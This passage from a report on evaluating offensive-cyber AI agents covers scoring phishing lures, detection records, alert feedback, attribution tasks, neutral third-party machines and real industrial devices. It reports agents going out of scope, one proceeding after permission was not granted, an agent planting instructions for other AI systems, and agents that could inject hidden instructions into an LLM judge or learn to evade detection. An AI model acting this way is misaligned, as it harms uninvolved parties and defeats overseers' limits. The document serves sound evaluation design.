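One remedy is to fix the rules beforehand. The judge answers a short list of questions, such as whether the message fits the employee's work and whether the employee would normally do what it asks. A written rule then turns the answers into a decision to open or refuse. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* uses a similar method to rate how hard a scenario would be for a person. Its scoring tables describe each score, and a second expert reviews the ratings before the test is used. Fixed rules make judges more consistent, but they favor the kinds of lure that the rule writer thought of, so an agent that found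 a new way to win someone's trust could fail.

The other remedy is to have several people rate each lure. The testers save every lure, remove anything that identifies the agent, mix in genuine messages and lures written by people, and ask the raters whether they would open each one. The testers can then report the share of raters who would open a lure, such as four out of ten, instead of one person's decision, and measure how far the raters agree.

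As an invented example, two raters judge the same 100 lures. One would open 50 and the other 60. They both open 40 and both refuse 30, so they agree on 70. This sounds respectable, but two people who opened lures at random at these rates would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

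A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.40, the testers should improve their rules before comparing two agents by the lures each wrote.

Rating afterwards also takes less staff time than judging live. If ten attempts produce five lures each and five people each spend three minutes on every lure, the rating takes 12.5 hours. A live judge would have to be available for as long as the agents were running. The median attempt by the faster model on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so ten attempts of that length, run one after another, would require a judge to be available for 154 hours.

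But an agent can't wait a week to learn whether its message worked. The simplest solution is to test the lure separately from the rest of the intrusion. The testers rate the lure, then give every agent the same foothold whatever the rating, so that a harsh rating doesn't spoil the rest of the attempt. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the agent no longer depends on its own lure, and the test never produces a single figure for the whole intrusion. The testers can report both parts and leave readers to combine them.

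A language model could play the employee during the attempt, allowing a conversation instead of a single message. It would be cheap and would treat every agent alike, but it might accept messages no person would believe, or reject ones most people would believe. An agent could also hide instructions to the model in its message. In the July incident, an agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems would follow them. Testers would therefore have to check the model's decisions against human ratings on a sample of lures. AISI's published statistical framework for assessing the reliability of AI judges would help.

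### A detection record for every action

Matching commands to the traces they leave is easier with agents than with people, because the program that connects an agent to its tools can save each command with its exact time. Testers could then sort actions into those that left no trace, those that appeared in a log but caused no alert, and those that caused an alert. At Crossed Swords, Maennel had to reconstruct this by hand for one mail server.

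Agents appear to be noisy. *AgentCyberRange* reports that they repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, but the success rates don't reflect this. Slow, quiet scanning uses more tokens, so under a fixed budget a careful agent may complete fewer steps than a careless one and score lower. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues for measuring ability at a cost limit, and recording detections as well would show how well the agent avoided notice within that limit.

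The range also needs ordinary activity. On an idle network every event comes from the agent, so even a poor analyst could find it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* shows that testers can vary this activity systematically. Its experiments changed the simulated user traffic, the attacker's strategy and the network layout.

The number of alerts depends on the detection rules, which the testers choose. A different product might flag half as many actions, or different ones. The testers can't avoid this, but they can save the raw data and run several sets of rules over the same attempts. If one agent sets off fewer alerts under every set, the comparison is fairly safe. If the ranking changes with the rules, the testers can't tell from alert counts alone which agent is harder to detect.

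The time of the first urgent alert is more useful than the total number of alerts. Suppose it comes three hours into a 15-hour attempt. A team that takes two hours to respond would have cut off the machine at hour five, and a team that takes ten would have done so at hour 13. Assessors can check how far the agent had got by each point, so one attempt gives an estimate for many kinds of defender. The estimate probably understates the agent's ability, because the agent might have found another way in after losing the machine.

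### Should the agent see its own alerts?

Frankenstack shows trainees their own traces so that they learn to hide. In a test, only the assessors should see the alerts at first. A real intruder can't normally see them, so an agent that could would seem stealthier than it is. Its step score might also rise, because alerts reveal something about the network, as the Crossed Swords trainees noticed in 2017. And the attempts would produce long records of an agent setting off an alarm, changing its method and trying again, which is the material a developer would need to train a model to evade detection.

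Testers still have reason to add a second condition with feedback. Feedback isn't entirely unrealistic, since skilled attackers can buy common security products and rehearse against them. It would also help testers learn whether a noisy agent doesn't know that its actions are visible, or knows but can't hide them. But alerts on AISI's ranges had no consequences for the agent, so it had no reason to be quiet. Testers could answer part of the question more simply by first telling the agent that detection counts as failure.

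| What the agent knows | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The goal only | How noisy the agent is by default |
| The goal, and that detection counts as failure | Whether it can be quiet when it tries |
| The same, plus its own alerts as they appear | How quickly it learns to avoid a particular detection system |

The second row should be the standard condition because it most closely resembles a real attack. The third seems justified only occasionally, such as when a developer is deciding whether to release a model to people who could set up their own practice range. An agent that is already quiet without feedback would gain little from receiving it. If testers run this condition, they should use widely known detection products, name only the type of alert and not the rule behind it, give the agent no memory of earlier attempts, and keep the transcripts away from anyone who trains models.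 The financial cost is small by comparison, at about $1,700 for ten more attempts at the median price of the cheaper model on Zero Energy.

The testers could also let someone act on the alerts, as the blue team sometimes does. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same attacks with and without an AI defender. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the share of targets the attacker captured fell from 100% to zero with the best defensive set-up, though each session lasted only an hour. On a separate company network the attacker still took over machines, but 45% fewer, and progressed three times as slowly. The researchers work for companies that sell security agents and cyber ranges, so an independent repetition would be welcome, but the method is sound because only the defender changed.

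The same experiments show why detection time alone is not enough. On the company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did. It then locked itself out and failed to replace stolen passwords, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. RAND notes that tests with active defenders cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. An AI defender costs less, but the results still depend on its skill, so testers would have to use the same version for every agent they compare.

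### An attribution task

No published range for AI agents appears to score attribution. Such a test would show whether an agent can weigh conflicting evidence and judge how confident to be in its conclusion. Agents can draw conclusions from small traces. In work that AISI published in April 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in a closed test environment, identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

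As in a fair test of the trainees, the culprit would have to vary and some clues would have to be false. The agent would give a probability for each suspect before learning the answer. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the true values, 1 for the culprit and 0 for every other suspect, so a lower score is better.

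Suppose the suspects are Crimsonia, Revalia and a criminal group, and the culprit is Crimsonia. An agent that gives them probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20% scores 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14. One that gives all three equal probabilities scores about 0.67, and one that gives Revalia 90% and the others 5% each scores 0.95² + 0.9² + 0.05², or about 1.72. Confident mistakes get much worse scores, which suits a task where a mistake could mean attacking the wrong country.

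Most attackers never need to attribute anything, so an attribution task is a weak measure of how dangerous an agent is. That is a good reason to take attribution out of the intrusion test. Testers could assess it separately by giving the agent a prepared folder of logs and memory copies, with no network to attack. That version would take minutes, and they could repeat it hundreds of times. It would not show whether an agent knows which evidence to collect, so an agent meant for responsive cyber defence would still need the full version. The testers would also have to vary their habits, because an agent as observant as OpenClaw might notice that the same person had invented all three suspects and work out which clues were fake.

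### Neutral third parties

A step score gives full credit to an agent that reaches its target through a system it had no permission to touch. In Crossed Swords, a neutral country's servers lie in the trainees' way, and a range for AI agents could include a similar obstacle. Its builders could add a few machines belonging to a fictional neutral company, make them an easier way in than the permitted route, and clearly tell the agent not to enter them. A person should complete the permitted route before any agent is tested, to rule out a mistake like the one in AISI's July instructions.

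The agent should also be able to ask for permission, and testers should give every agent the same answer after the same delay. According to Socket, GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked, got no approval and went ahead anyway. Testers who recorded only the final breach would miss the request, and the request shows that the agent had recognised the limit.

The share of attempts with any breach is easier to interpret than the number of breaches. The 19 out-of-scope actions AISI reported formed a few connected episodes, and most came from one agent. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). Even these shares should be treated with caution, because the instructions were faulty and the attempts were not fully independent.

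A breach on a range matters even if the agent believes nothing there is real, because it could hold the same belief while connected to real systems. Anthropic reports that in its four incidents, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. A clear rule applies whatever the agent believes, and it is better to see the agent break it on the range. Breaches are also much easier to find there. Anthropic had to have Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for signs of trouble, while the log of a simulated neutral company lists every visitor.

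### Real industrial devices

A physical controller would show whether an agent can affect real equipment that has undiscovered flaws. A separate sensor would have to confirm the effect, because an attacker who controls the device may also control what it reports.

Many attempts may never reach the industrial part of the range, however. On Cooling Tower, even the best result in May was three complete attempts out of ten. If the other seven stopped before the industrial part, ten such attempts on a range with a real device would give only three observations of agents using it. Only one agent can use the device at a time, so ten attempts of 15 hours each would occupy it for more than six days.

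Testers can reduce the waste by starting some attempts right next to the device, past the office network. They could run most attempts on a software copy and a few on the real equipment, to check that results on the copy carry over. If an agent opens the simulated breaker nine times in ten but the real one only twice in ten, the copy is too easy. Checking the copy is the only use of hardware that a software range can't replace, and a laboratory might need to do it once for each type of device, not for each new AI model.

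### Two agents with the same step score

In an invented example, two agents each make ten attempts on a range with 32 steps. The steps lead to two objectives, which are stealing a file from a ministry and cutting the power to a military base. Both agents typically complete 24 steps, though not the same ones.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed, typical attempt | 24 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
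| Urgent alerts, typical attempt | 31 | 0 |
| Steps completed before the first urgent alert | 8 | all 24 |
| Attempts with an out-of-scope action | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Attempts that named the right culprit | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Attempts that cut the power | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A and B have the same step score, but few people would treat them alike. A small power company with no security team should worry more about A, while a company with good monitoring and valuable files should worry more about B, which could stay inside its network for a long time. A laboratory choosing an agent to run with internet access would prefer B, as would an investigator seeking help tracing an attack.

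The separate scores also let the assessors ask how many of A's blackouts stayed within the rules, which the step score would hide. In all six attempts in which A left the permitted area, it caused a blackout by going through the neutral company's server. That leaves only three blackouts within the rules, against one for B. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. A can still cut the power, which matters to anyone worried about criminals who ignore rules, but the attempts don't show that it is much better than B at doing so by the permitted route.

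Suppose the assessors want a single number, so they turn each measure into a mark out of 100. Both agents get 75 for steps. The stealth mark is the percentage of all 32 steps completed before an urgent alert, which gives A 25 and B 75. A and B get 40 and 100 for scope, 30 and 90 for attribution, and 90 and 10 for physical effect.

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for each measure | 52 | 70 |
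| 60% for physical effect, 10% for each of the others | 71 | 40 |

The ranking depends entirely on the weights. Agreeing on them in advance would prevent assessors from picking the winner, but the total would still have no meaning, because an agent with high marks for stealth and physical effect is more dangerous, while one with a high mark for scope is safer to use. B's perfect record on scope raises its total, even though the test was supposed to measure how capable an attacker it is.

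Real exercises have the same difficulty. In the Czech exercise described in *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises*, the two lowest teams finished with 66,168 and 65,031 points. The last-placed team earned over 11,000 more points than the other for keeping its services running, but lost 9,500 for requesting help from the organisers, while the other lost 4,000. Someone choosing a team to keep a railway's systems running might well prefer the last-placed one.

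Decision-makers do want a summary, and Irregular provides one for scenario difficulty. Its formula combines the ratings of different skills so that the hardest one dominates. A step rated 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden comes out at 3.2, so the stealth rating barely affects the total. Irregular calls the overall score coarse and publishes the profile of each step next to it. For agents, a separate limit for each concern would be better still, for example that no agent with a breach in any attempt gets internet access. A decision-maker can apply such a limit without knowing the other scores.

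### What each feature costs

Published ranges already have parts of most of these features, so a new test would not start from nothing.

| Feature | Work to build it once | Extra work for each attempt | Who already does part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects with several routes | Building and solving every route | Reviewing unplanned routes | *AgentCyberRange*, Irregular, AISI on Zero Energy |
| Judged lures | Fictional employees, rules, sample lures | About 15 minutes of rating per lure | Irregular |
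| Detection record | Sensors, rules, ordinary traffic | Storage | *AgentCyberRange*, with decoys and defences but no stealth score |
| Attribution | Several culprits with evidence | Almost none | No published range known |
| Neutral third parties | A few machines and clear instructions | Reviewing borderline actions | AISI, which monitors scope separately |
| Real devices | Buying, connecting and copying the equipment | Resetting, repairs, an engineer on call | A US national laboratory, on a model water plant |

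The detection record and the neutral company give the most information for the money because they produce results in every attempt, including those that fail. If an agent completes five steps and then fails, the test still shows whether it raised alerts and whether it respected the limits. Including several routes costs more, since each one has to be built and then solved by a person, and Irregular lists high design complexity among the drawbacks of its full simulations. It also warns that solutions could leak into the text on which developers train their models, which would waste the money spent on a range with four routes.

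Real devices cost the most and provide the least information. Agents reach them only at the end of an intrusion, which most agents have not finished, and a software copy checked once against the original would show much of the same. Live human judges are the next worst value, because rating the lures afterwards gives a better measurement in a fraction of the hours. Attribution takes little effort to test as a separate exercise, but it is hard to justify inside an intrusion test unless the agent's job is to find out who attacked.
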